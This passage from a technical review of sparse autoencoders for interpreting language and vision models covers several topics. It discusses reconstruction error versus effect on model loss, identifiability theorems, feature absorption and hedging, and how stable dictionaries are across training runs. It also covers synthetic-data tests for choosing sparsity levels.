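The SAE in the last row harmed predictions least and used about half as many active atoms as the ordinary SAE, but it reconstructed the activations at its own layer less accurately. Activation error and model loss therefore rank these two dictionaries in opposite orders. The advantage in loss was larger at equal sparsity. At L0 values from 50 to 300, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did.

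Part of the gap in activation error is harmless. GPT-2 rescales activations before using them, so a reconstruction that is too short can work nearly as well as one of the right length. Rescaling the reconstructions before measuring the error greatly improved the end-to-end SAEs' explained variance, but it was still lower than the ordinary SAE's.

At another layer, Braun and colleagues found a cluster of 593 atoms in the ordinary SAE, compared with two in the end-to-end SAE that matched later layers. The atoms had no common theme, but they all pointed away from the direction along which the activations vary most. To test whether this direction mattered, the researchers replaced each activation's component along it with the component from a different text, leaving out the first token of each text. This barely changed GPT-2's predictions (a KL divergence of 0.01). The same replacement along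 any of the next 29 principal directions changed them more. The ordinary SAE reconstructed the top direction accurately because it carried a lot of variance, even though the activations' exact values along it hardly affected the output after the first token.

A dictionary could achieve low model loss and still be a poor description of how the network normally produces its output, which is why Braun and colleagues added the second version. The SAEs trained only on the output had much larger errors than the ordinary SAE at every later layer, so GPT-2 may have reached similar predictions by a different computation.

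The disagreement may be fairly easy to reduce. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and used a mixture of squared error and KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the rise in next-token loss by 20–50%. Small adjustments to the language model around the SAE helped similarly, but combining the two methods added little. Karvonen concluded that SAEs trained on squared error share a common, easily corrected error. On that view, most of their atoms are sound, but squared error gives the wrong weight to some details that the output is sensitive to. After the correction, other benchmark scores rose or fell depending on the task and the type of SAE.

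He and colleagues found substantial explained variance throughout Qwen3-1.7B, but for two of the three kinds of activation they studied, reconstructions harmed the model's predictions much more in layers 2–4 than in the first two layers. The harm gradually decreased in deeper layers. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports a similar mismatch across model sizes, finding that at fixed sparsity, larger models had inflated explained variance because their activations varied more, even though reconstruction harmed their predictions more.

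### What is left in the error

If the leftover error came only from features that are too rare to get an atom, a wide enough dictionary would remove it. But in Gao and colleagues' scaling formula, the term that doesn't depend on width is about 0.19 with 64 active atoms, or 40% of the error predicted for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. Shi and colleagues report a similar fit to SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B, in which the fraction of variance unexplained at width $n$ is

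$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

By this formula, going from 16,384 atoms to about a million lowers the error from 0.31 to 0.22, and no number of atoms gets it below 0.186.

Gao and colleagues suspected that activations contain a dense, unstructured component, something like Gaussian noise. When they trained SAEs on Gaussian noise, the error fell with width $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 activations. Doubling the width removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on activations. This supports their explanation, since extra atoms would hardly reduce a noise-like component. But the constant error term comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the widths anyone has tried, so it isn't a proven limit, and a different method might still reduce the error.

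Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the error itself. They tested how well a linear function of the activation $x$ could predict the error $x - \hat{x}$. The reason for this test is clearest when a dictionary has no atom for a perpendicular feature $d$. The error from the missing feature is then

$$(d \cdot x)\,d,$$

which is a linear function of $x$, so the prediction is perfect. If the dictionary does have the atom but a threshold removes its small coefficients, the error is equal to the feature's contribution when the feature is weak and zero when it is strong. No linear function matches that exactly.

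They applied the test to existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the linear functions on 150,000 activations and checking them on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the functions predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, averaged over dimensions, and 70–95% of the variance in its squared length. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the activation. If the functions were only undoing shrinkage, the two would point in almost exactly the same direction.

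In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the error was smaller in wider dictionaries with the same L0, while the nonlinear part stayed about constant. Widening therefore seems to remove the part that looks like missing features. To test whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its atoms scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. A slower, more accurate search for the best coefficients reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

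Both parts of the reconstruction error affect the language model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstructions, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the part's size. The errors also occurred in much the same places for small and large dictionaries, so the average error can be low even when a large dictionary reconstructs particular texts poorly.

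Splitting the error into predictable and unpredictable parts is only a rough guide to what it contains. Shi and colleagues caution that predictable error need not consist of interpretable features, and that averaging over dimensions does not give the predictable share of the total error. But the results of O'Neill and colleagues are consistent with some of the error coming from features the dictionary lacks. A smaller share of the error left by their medical SAEs was linearly predictable, as expected if more atoms were available for medical features.

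### Errors of the same size can do different damage

Engels and colleagues also discuss a 2024 experiment in which the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. If SAE errors are systematically worse than random ones, a dictionary might not become more faithful to the network as its squared error falls.

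Later work questioned Gurnee's comparison of SAE errors with random ones. Gurnee's random errors spread evenly over all directions, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found further evidence that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards other real activations than to changes in random directions. Random errors like Gurnee's therefore have unusually little effect on the model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used random errors that follow the natural variation of the activations and found that ordinary SAE errors had about the same effect.

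Ordinary SAE errors probably aren't unusually harmful, given their directions. But an error's length is still a poor guide to its effect, because errors of the same length can change the output several times more in some directions than in others.

Some researchers include the reconstruction error in their explanations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* traces how atoms contribute to a behaviour and treats the error as an extra component called an error node. Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model. They also describe a study in which dictionaries rebuilt the outputs of a model's layers, and 39% of the paths from input to output, weighted by strength, still passed through error nodes. In both cases, the atoms were only part of the explanation.

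A dictionary may reconstruct an activation almost perfectly even though most of the reconstruction comes from atoms that no one has interpreted. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". The SAE explained 99.7% of the variance at the last token. The ten most active atoms for each input explained 84%, but the ten most specific to names explained only 21.2%. The fifteen atoms that the study interpreted as representing the task's structure together explained 30.7%.

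## Why different dictionaries can have the same error

A better measure of error still can't single out one dictionary, because other dictionaries always give exactly the same reconstructions. Take codes $U$ and atoms $V$, and let $R$ be any invertible matrix with one row and one column per atom. Then

$$UV^\top = U R R^{-1} V^\top = (UR)\,(VR^{-\top})^\top.$$

For any invertible $R$, the codes $UR$ and the atoms $VR^{-\top}$ give the same reconstruction of every activation as $U$ and $V$, so squared error, explained variance and the effect on the network's output are all identical. In the four-activation example, one such $R$ turns the true dictionary into two-component PCA. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical version of this result: a linear autoencoder with no more atoms than dimensions finds the best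 subspace, but its atoms can be any directions that span that subspace.

Sparsity is supposed to remove this freedom. Suppose each feature occurs alone in at least one activation. The true code of such an activation has one non-zero coefficient, so multiplying it by $R$ gives a multiple of one row of $R$. If the new code must also have only one non-zero coefficient, that row can have only one non-zero entry. When this holds for every row, $R$ can only reorder and rescale the atoms, which is harmless.

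The argument depends on the zeros in the true codes. Squires and Ravikumar give an example without zeros, in which the coefficients are independent Gaussian numbers and a matrix $G$ turns them into activations. The distribution of the activations then depends only on $GG^\top$. Replacing $G$ with $GR$, for any rotation $R$, leaves $GG^\top$ unchanged, so no amount of data could reveal the right directions.

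### When sparsity fixes the answer

The simple argument is not enough because real codes have more than one active atom and dictionaries usually have more atoms than dimensions. The classical theory adds conditions on the atoms and the data.

One condition uses the spark of a dictionary, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) defines as the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707) have a spark of 3, because no two of them are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are dependent. The activation (1, 1) has two exact codes in this dictionary, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.414).

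If an activation has two different exact codes with at most $k$ active atoms each, their difference is a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that sums to zero. A spark above $2k$ makes this impossible, so each activation has at most one such code. The spark can't exceed the number of dimensions plus one, so in 768 dimensions this guarantee can hold only for $k$ up to 384. Random dictionaries practically always reach the maximum spark, but computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard.

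Spark covers only exact reconstruction. Two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are linearly independent, but swapping one for the other moves the reconstruction by just 0.14 while moving the code by 1.41. A small error can therefore hide a large change in the code. The restricted isometry property limits this. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2 \le \lVert Vf\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2$$

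for every code $f$ with few active atoms, which means that small groups of atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular. For two atoms of length 1, the smallest possible $\delta$ is the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so it is 0.6 for the true dictionary of the running example. If the property holds for groups of $2k$ atoms and two $k$-sparse codes both rebuild an activation to within a distance $\epsilon$, the codes differ by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$.

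The data must also contain enough different combinations of features. Suppose features 1 and 2 always occur together in varying amounts. Their activations fill a plane, and any two non-parallel atoms in that plane can reconstruct each activation with two coefficients. If feature 1 also occurs with feature 3, those activations fill another plane, and the two planes intersect along the direction of feature 1.

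*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that if the activations are varied enough and the dictionary's spark is above $2k$, the sparse codes determine the dictionary up to order and scale. For $m$ atoms with $k$ active, one version of the theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ activations, which is 940,800 for 16 atoms with 3 active and about $10^{294}$ for 16,384 atoms with 50 active. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that a number of combinations of active atoms that grows only polynomially can be enough to recover some or all of the atoms, even with noise and a dictionary wider than necessary.

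*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to TopK SAEs. It assumes varied data, zero error, and an encoder that returns the code $f$ whenever it receives $Vf$. The encoder assumption implies the spark condition, because if two sparse codes had the same reconstruction, the encoder would have to return two different outputs for one input. Under these assumptions, every training run must find the same atoms. SAEs on language models have errors far from zero, though, so the theorem describes an ideal that they may or may not approach.

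### Feature absorption

Sparsity can favour the wrong dictionary when features usually occur together, and it can also do so when one feature never occurs without another. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, where $d_1$ represents "dog" and $d_2$ represents whatever the network adds for a labrador. Half the activations are $d_1$, for other dogs, and half are $d_1 + d_2$, for labradors. Two dictionaries rebuild all of them exactly:

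| Atoms | Error | L0 | Average ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ and $d_2$ | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $d_1$ and $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 1 | 1.21 |

The wrong pair is sparser by both measures. Its "dog" atom is inactive on every labrador because the labrador atom has absorbed the dog direction, which is called feature absorption. Dorrell credits its discovery in SAEs to Chanin and colleagues and gives the example of an atom for words starting with S that is inactive on the word "short", which has its own atom.

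The example doesn't contradict the classical theorems, because they require more varied data than a set in which $d_2$ never occurs without $d_1$. If the data also include activations that contain only $d_2$, the wrong pair needs two atoms for each of them, one with a negative coefficient. The wrong pair then has the lower L0 only if $d_2$ occurs with $d_1$ more often than alone. If coefficients can't be negative, as in most SAEs, the wrong pair can't reconstruct those activations exactly.

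Dorrell proved that under an ℓ1 penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains an atom that is active only when another atom is. A short calculation shows why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the coefficients of the dog and labrador atoms, with $z_2$ positive only when $z_1$ is, and let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the atoms. For a small $\epsilon$,

$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = (z_1 - \epsilon z_2)\,d_1 + z_2\,(d_2 + \epsilon d_1).$$

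Adding a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the dog atom to the labrador atom lets the dog coefficient fall by $\epsilon z_2$ without changing any reconstruction. The labrador atom becomes longer by about $\epsilon c$, so scaling it back to length 1 raises its coefficient by about $\epsilon c z_2$. The penalty therefore falls by an amount proportional to $\epsilon(1-c)z_2$, which is positive unless the two atoms are identical. This change improves any dictionary with a full "dog" atom and a separate "labrador" atom.

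Dorrell checked the pairwise form of the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of atoms on the kind of text used in training. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for instance, an atom for French loan words was active whenever an atom for words like "as" was. This suggests that training removes such hierarchies from the dictionary. A network may therefore have a concept of dogs even if its SAE has no atom that covers all dogs.

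### What the theorems about SAEs assume

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) showed that an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering any true feature. The paper approximates the loss using inputs that each contain one feature. This approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every feature that occurs alone, which can happen when several wrong atoms add up to each feature. In an example with four features, the SAE had almost no error, but its atoms were rotated away from all four.

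This mainly comes from the ambiguity of $R$ again, because their loss counts only error. If each feature, when it appears alone, could activate only one atom, zero error would require that atom to point along the feature. Training can also stop at a worse solution. Tang and colleagues give a case with two features in which one atom points halfway between them and the other atom is dead. The loss is well above zero, but its gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays there.

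The approximation requires each of the $n$ features to occur in at most $1/n$ of inputs, or at most one feature per input on average. The paper's benchmark has 1,000 features that each occur in 1% of inputs, so about ten occur at once and the guarantee no longer applies. TopK SAEs still recovered 84.9% of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95. ReLU SAEs recovered none, and their average best cosine similarity was 0.205, hardly better than the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions. The theorem therefore shows that this failure can happen, but how often it does depends on the SAE's design.

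Even a dictionary that is the same in every run may not determine the codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives a dictionary for which two encoders reach the same error with different active atoms. With $k=2$, it could contain (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. The spark is 3, so the classical condition for unique codes fails, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that sparse-coding researchers have long known about such cases. Their general construction puts all the atoms in a $k$-dimensional subspace. For an SAE with 40 active atoms and 768-dimensional activations, such a dictionary would span at most 40 dimensions and reconstruct poorly, so the theorem shows that codes may not be unique but does not describe trained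 SAEs.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that an SAE with enough atoms can recover the true features if they are so rare that practically every input contains at most one, and if no two feature directions have a positive inner product. This solution is also unique if the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features. The condition on inner products is very restrictive, because at most $2d$ directions can satisfy it in a space of $d$ dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the limit is 1,536 features, far fewer than the number of atoms in most SAEs.

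When several features occur together, the codes can be wrong even if the atoms are right. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the true features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This reconstructs the activation exactly, with two atoms instead of three, but it misses the third feature and understates the second.

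Nelson and colleagues prove a positive theorem with weaker requirements. Restricted isometry must hold only on the atoms active in pairs of inputs that actually occur, no two atoms can always occur together, and the coefficients must vary enough within each combination of atoms. If two SAEs meet these conditions and both have low error on almost every input, their atoms and codes nearly agree up to order and sign, and the disagreement vanishes as the error goes to zero. When they translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, they found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

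Researchers only partly know how close trained SAEs come to meeting these conditions. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the squared error was 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, whereas the theorem gives near-exact agreement only for very small errors. Nelson and colleagues also measured how far sets of 80 relevant atoms were from perpendicular. The root-mean-square deviation was about 0.43, where 0 means perpendicular. The value of $\delta$ depends on the largest deviation, which must be at least as big. Moreover, the conditions concern the learned codes, not the true features, so two SAEs that have absorbed "dog" into "labrador" in the same way can satisfy all of them.

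### How much dictionaries change between runs

Researchers can check whether an SAE trained again on a real network from a different random start finds the same atoms. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms, as in the tests of PCA, K-means and NMF. In the *Archetypal SAE* paper, Fel and colleagues trained each SAE four times on DINOv2, a large vision model. The average was 0.54 for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and 0.71 for ℓ1 SAEs, although the ℓ1 SAEs had higher error. Fel and colleagues take a value near 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half the concepts stay and half are new. The average alone doesn't establish this, because it would also be 0.54 if every atom had shifted by about 57°.

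Agreement between SAEs trained from different random starts varies a lot across studies. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their atoms, and that TopK SAEs depended more on the random start than ReLU SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues reached an average match of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations. On DINOv2, Nelson and colleagues reached 0.836, where Fel and colleagues had measured 0.54. The two DINOv2 studies used different widths and numbers of active atoms, and Nelson and colleagues report that stability depends strongly on training details such as initialisation, so a low value is not an inherent property of TopK SAEs.

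Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each atom of one SAE had a counterpart in the others, meaning an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most atoms reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

The unstable atoms matter less for reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable atoms, and their written descriptions mentioned fragments of words more often (38.9% versus 11.3%). Removing them barely changed the explained variance, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones to compensate for their lower frequency. So two dictionaries can have nearly the same error and still disagree about many of their rarer atoms.

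Gerasimov and colleagues think much of this disagreement is the rotation ambiguity on a smaller scale, in which different runs find the same subspace but learn different atoms within it. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms from their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another, which supports this view. However, the unstable atoms span the equivalent of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance.

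### Two attempts to make dictionaries stable

Fel and colleagues constrain each atom in an archetypal SAE to be a weighted average of real activations. This keeps the atom inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 K-means centroids and learn only the weights. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each atom move a small distance away from its weighted average.

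On DINOv2, RA-SAE raised the average match from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary TopK SAE. Convex-NMF was equally stable but explained only 55.5%. RA-SAE and the TopK SAE are practically the same in error and sparsity, but only RA-SAE finds similar atoms every time.

Part of the gain may come from how the method works rather than from finding better atoms. In the published pseudocode, the weights start as an identity matrix, so runs that share the same centroids also start with the same atoms. RA-SAE's atoms are also more alike than TopK's, which makes atoms from two runs easier to match. The closest pair has a cosine similarity of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK, and a single direction carries about 17% of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7%. Nearly parallel atoms can also make the codes less certain, which follows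 from the restricted isometry bound.

Nelson and colleagues change the SAE itself. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative, and penalizes atoms that are active together when they are far from perpendicular. Another version also uses five encoding steps instead of one. The table gives results for Pythia-160M / DINOv2, all with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active. "AbsTopK" allows negative coefficients but has no penalty. The last column is the number of active atoms that two runs share for an input, divided by the number active in either run.

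| SAE | Squared error | Match between atoms | Overlap of active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 / 0.217 | 0.813 / 0.836 | 0.398 / 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 / 0.235 | 0.873 / 0.862 | 0.631 / 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.179 / 0.237 | 0.858 / 0.846 | 0.526 / 0.585 |
| iSAE, five steps | 0.148 / 0.191 | 0.797 / 0.807 | 0.375 / 0.356 |

None of the variants beats TopK on both error and stability. The five-step version has the lowest error on both networks but the least stable atoms and codes. Most of the gain in matching atoms comes from allowing negative coefficients, since adding the penalty slightly lowers the match. The codes also vary more than one would expect from the atoms. For TopK on Pythia, the dictionaries match at 0.813, but the codes overlap at 0.398, which means that only about 23 of the 40 active atoms are the same in both runs.

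### Stable atoms can still be wrong

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat stability across runs as a main criterion, partly because it can substitute for comparing learned features with the true ones, which isn't possible in real networks. They tested this on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, using SAEs with exactly the right width. The match between runs rose along with the match to the true features and ended at a similar value. TopK SAEs matched the true features at 0.97, and ordinary SAEs at 0.63.

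The labrador example shows why this can't hold in general. With two atoms and one active atom per input, zero error requires atoms along $d_1$ and $d_1+d_2$. Every successful run would therefore find the same two atoms, including one that is 45° away from the true feature, and more runs would only make a researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues found, using artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, that SAEs whose runs match one another more closely can match the true features less closely. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.572 for matching one another and 0.479 for matching the true features. A variant that learns nested groups of atoms scored 0.538 and 0.502, so choosing the SAE with the more consistent runs would have meant choosing the less accurate one. Runs of the SAE that Wang and colleagues propose, which puts its atoms in a fixed order, matched the true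 features more closely (0.814) than they matched one another (0.664).

Instability is stronger evidence than stability, but it also has limits. If two runs represent the same feature by atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.54, the atoms are 57° apart, and at least one of them must be 28° or more from the true direction. This reasoning fails if the feature has no single true direction, as with the circle of weekdays, which several choices of atoms can describe equally well. It also fails if the network has more features than the dictionary has atoms, because two runs may then find different features that are all real.

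## Tests on artificial data with known features

Only artificial data let researchers check whether a stable and accurate dictionary is also the right one. The usual method is to pick a set of directions $d_i$ as the true features, decide at random which features each input contains and how strongly, and add them up:

$$x = \sum_i c_i \, d_i$$

The SAE trains on millions of these activations without access to the directions $d_i$ or the strengths $c_i$. The researcher then compares its atoms with the true features in two ways.

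One way to compare the learned atoms with the known features is by direction. The researcher finds the atom with the highest cosine similarity to each feature, then either averages these similarities or counts the features whose similarity is above a threshold. Some studies also require a one-to-one matching, so that no atom counts for two features. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery percentages depend on the matching rule. The threshold also affects these percentages. An atom 22.5° away from its feature has a cosine similarity of 0.92, so it counts as a recovery at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.95.

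The other comparison looks at when atoms fire. Precision is the share of an atom's active inputs that contain the feature, and recall is the share of inputs with the feature on which the atom is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An atom can match a feature in direction but not in activation, or the reverse. In the earlier example of absorption, the "dog" atom points exactly along the dog direction but is active on only half of the dogs, so its F1 is 0.67. The labrador atom is active on all labradors and nothing else, so its F1 is 1, but it points 45° away from the labrador feature.

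### Why a tight limit rewards the wrong atoms

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used artificial data to study what happens when an SAE may use fewer atoms per input than the input has features. Two features with perpendicular unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are enough to show the effect. Each feature occurs alone in 10% of inputs, both occur together in another 10%, and neither occurs in the other 70%. Each has strength 1 whenever it occurs, and the SAE may use at most one atom per input.

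The table compares the true atoms with a pair in which each atom is tilted 22.5° towards the other.

| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, true atoms | Squared error, tilted atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ alone | 10% | 0 | 0.146 |
| $f_2$ alone | 10% | 0 | 0.146 |
| Both | 10% | 1 | 0.293 |
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.059 |

The true atoms reconstruct the input exactly when a feature occurs alone, but miss one feature entirely when both occur. The tilted atoms produce a small error on every input that contains a feature, but their average error is 41% lower. Keeping one atom correct and tilting the other by 31.7° lowers the error further, to 0.038.

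The limit in this example has to apply to each input separately. The inputs contain only 0.4 features on average, so a BatchTopK SAE with an average L0 of 1 could use both atoms on inputs that contain both features, and the true atoms would give no reconstruction error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that the same pressure exists for any number of perpendicular features in a TopK SAE without offsets. Suppose the atom for feature $i$ tilts by a small amount $\epsilon$ towards feature $j$. On inputs where both features are present with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$ but the TopK limit excludes atom $j$, the squared error falls by about $2\epsilon\, m_i m_j$. On other inputs, it rises in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the decrease exceeds the increase, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum and training would move away from it.

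Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this with five features in 20 dimensions, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. They started a BatchTopK SAE at the true dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. The atoms for those four all picked up some of the first feature's direction and nothing from one another. When the correlations were made negative, the four atoms picked up a negative amount of the first feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an atom for French poetry might in this way include a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

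The proof doesn't explain the negative amounts. Because strengths are positive, it implies that atoms should only contain positive amounts of other features. The likely explanation is the offset, which the trained SAEs have but the proof leaves out. An offset can supply the average contribution of the features that the limit excludes. If $f_0$ is less common on inputs with $f_1$ than on inputs overall, the atom for $f_1$ then has to subtract some of the $f_0$ that the offset added. This would also explain why uncorrelated features didn't mix.

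Researchers call this mixing feature hedging. Chanin and co-workers first described it in dictionaries with too few atoms. In the two-feature example, a dictionary with only one atom has an error of 0.2 if the atom lies along $f_1$, but 0.1 if it lies halfway between the features. Unlike absorption, which makes codes sparser, hedging lowers the error.

Reconstruction error can be much lower for a wrong dictionary than for the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this in a larger model with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, random correlations between features, and an average of 11 features per input. They trained an SAE with exactly 50 atoms and an L0 of 5, and compared it with the true dictionary under the same limit. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the true dictionary, even though the SAE's atoms were mixtures of features. Trained SAEs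 also had lower error than the true dictionary at other L0 values below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where their atoms bore little resemblance to the features. A method that found the true features would therefore look worse than existing SAEs on a trade-off curve, and its inventors might discard it.

### Whether L0 has a correct value

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features actually present, and is not a matter of preference as trade-off curves imply. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every atom was degraded, especially those for frequent features. At 18, many atoms were still correct, but others were mixtures of features.

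Training can also undo an L0 that is too high more easily than one that is too low. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 kept many wrong atoms even after it reached 11. The researchers suspect that the atoms learned at low L0 are a local minimum, because training has favoured them over the correct ones.

Too many active atoms can do more damage than the 50-feature model suggests. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occur only when others do. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine similarity between atoms and features was typically 0.5–0.7, and the codes had about ten times as many active atoms as the true codes. No run recovered the whole dictionary or merged the nested features,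 although merging is known to be the best solution for two such features. So proofs about the best possible SAE may not predict what training finds. However, the runs cover only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings.

On a real network nobody knows how many features are present, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed an indirect test. Theirs is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of atoms:

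$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert,$$

where $k$ is the width and the $d_i$ are now the learned atoms. The idea is that atoms which have picked up the same extra feature become more alike. If two otherwise perpendicular atoms contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i \gamma_j$ instead of 0. For the tilted pair in the two-feature example it is 0.71. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

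They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms and many L0 values on Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that point also did best at sparse probing, which measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a labelled concept from a few atoms. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they estimated the correct L0 to be 200–250. Most publicly available SAEs they checked, including ones for large models, have an L0 below 100. If these findings are right, most published trade-off curves compare designs in the range where wrong atoms give lower reconstruction error than correct ones.

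The agreement with sparse probing is encouraging because probing uses labels and $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't. But $c_{\text{dec}}$ seems better for detecting that L0 is too low than for finding a correct value. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it stays almost flat over a wide range of L0 that includes its minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. The test also assumes that true features are nearly perpendicular. If a network represents related concepts with similar directions, a correct dictionary contains similar atoms, and the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ may not occur at the correct L0.

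A second test suggests that a single L0 may not suit all atoms. The researchers projected Gemma activations onto the atoms, expecting mixed atoms to give projections widely spread around zero. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, much narrower at 200, and narrowest at 750, where a separate group of very high projections also appeared. They suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some atoms and too low for others, because a BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all of them. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each atom, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high. Shi and colleagues add that in later work by Chanin, the atoms' directions and their firing were most accurate at different values of L0.

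### Good reconstruction with few features found

Setting L0 correctly doesn't guarantee recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues gave the SAEs the true width and L0, but packed the features much more tightly. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with each feature present independently and an average of 20 per input. Earlier artificial tests often used about two features per dimension, but the 32 used here resembles the number of atoms per dimension in SAEs for language models.

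The tests used two kinds of data. In one, all features were equally frequent. In the other, the rarest feature appeared in about three in a million inputs and the most common in 6%, roughly imitating the many rare features in real networks. The tests covered four dictionary designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, whose atoms form nested groups.

| Data | Design | Explained variance | Features recovered |
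|---|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| Equal frequencies | The other three | about 0.67 | almost none |
| Varied frequencies | TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |
| Varied frequencies | The other three | about 0.71 | 7–9% |

When all features occurred equally often, only 3 of the 3,200 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom in the BatchTopK SAE. When frequencies varied, all four designs explained about the same amount of variance, even though TopK found about five times as many features as the others.

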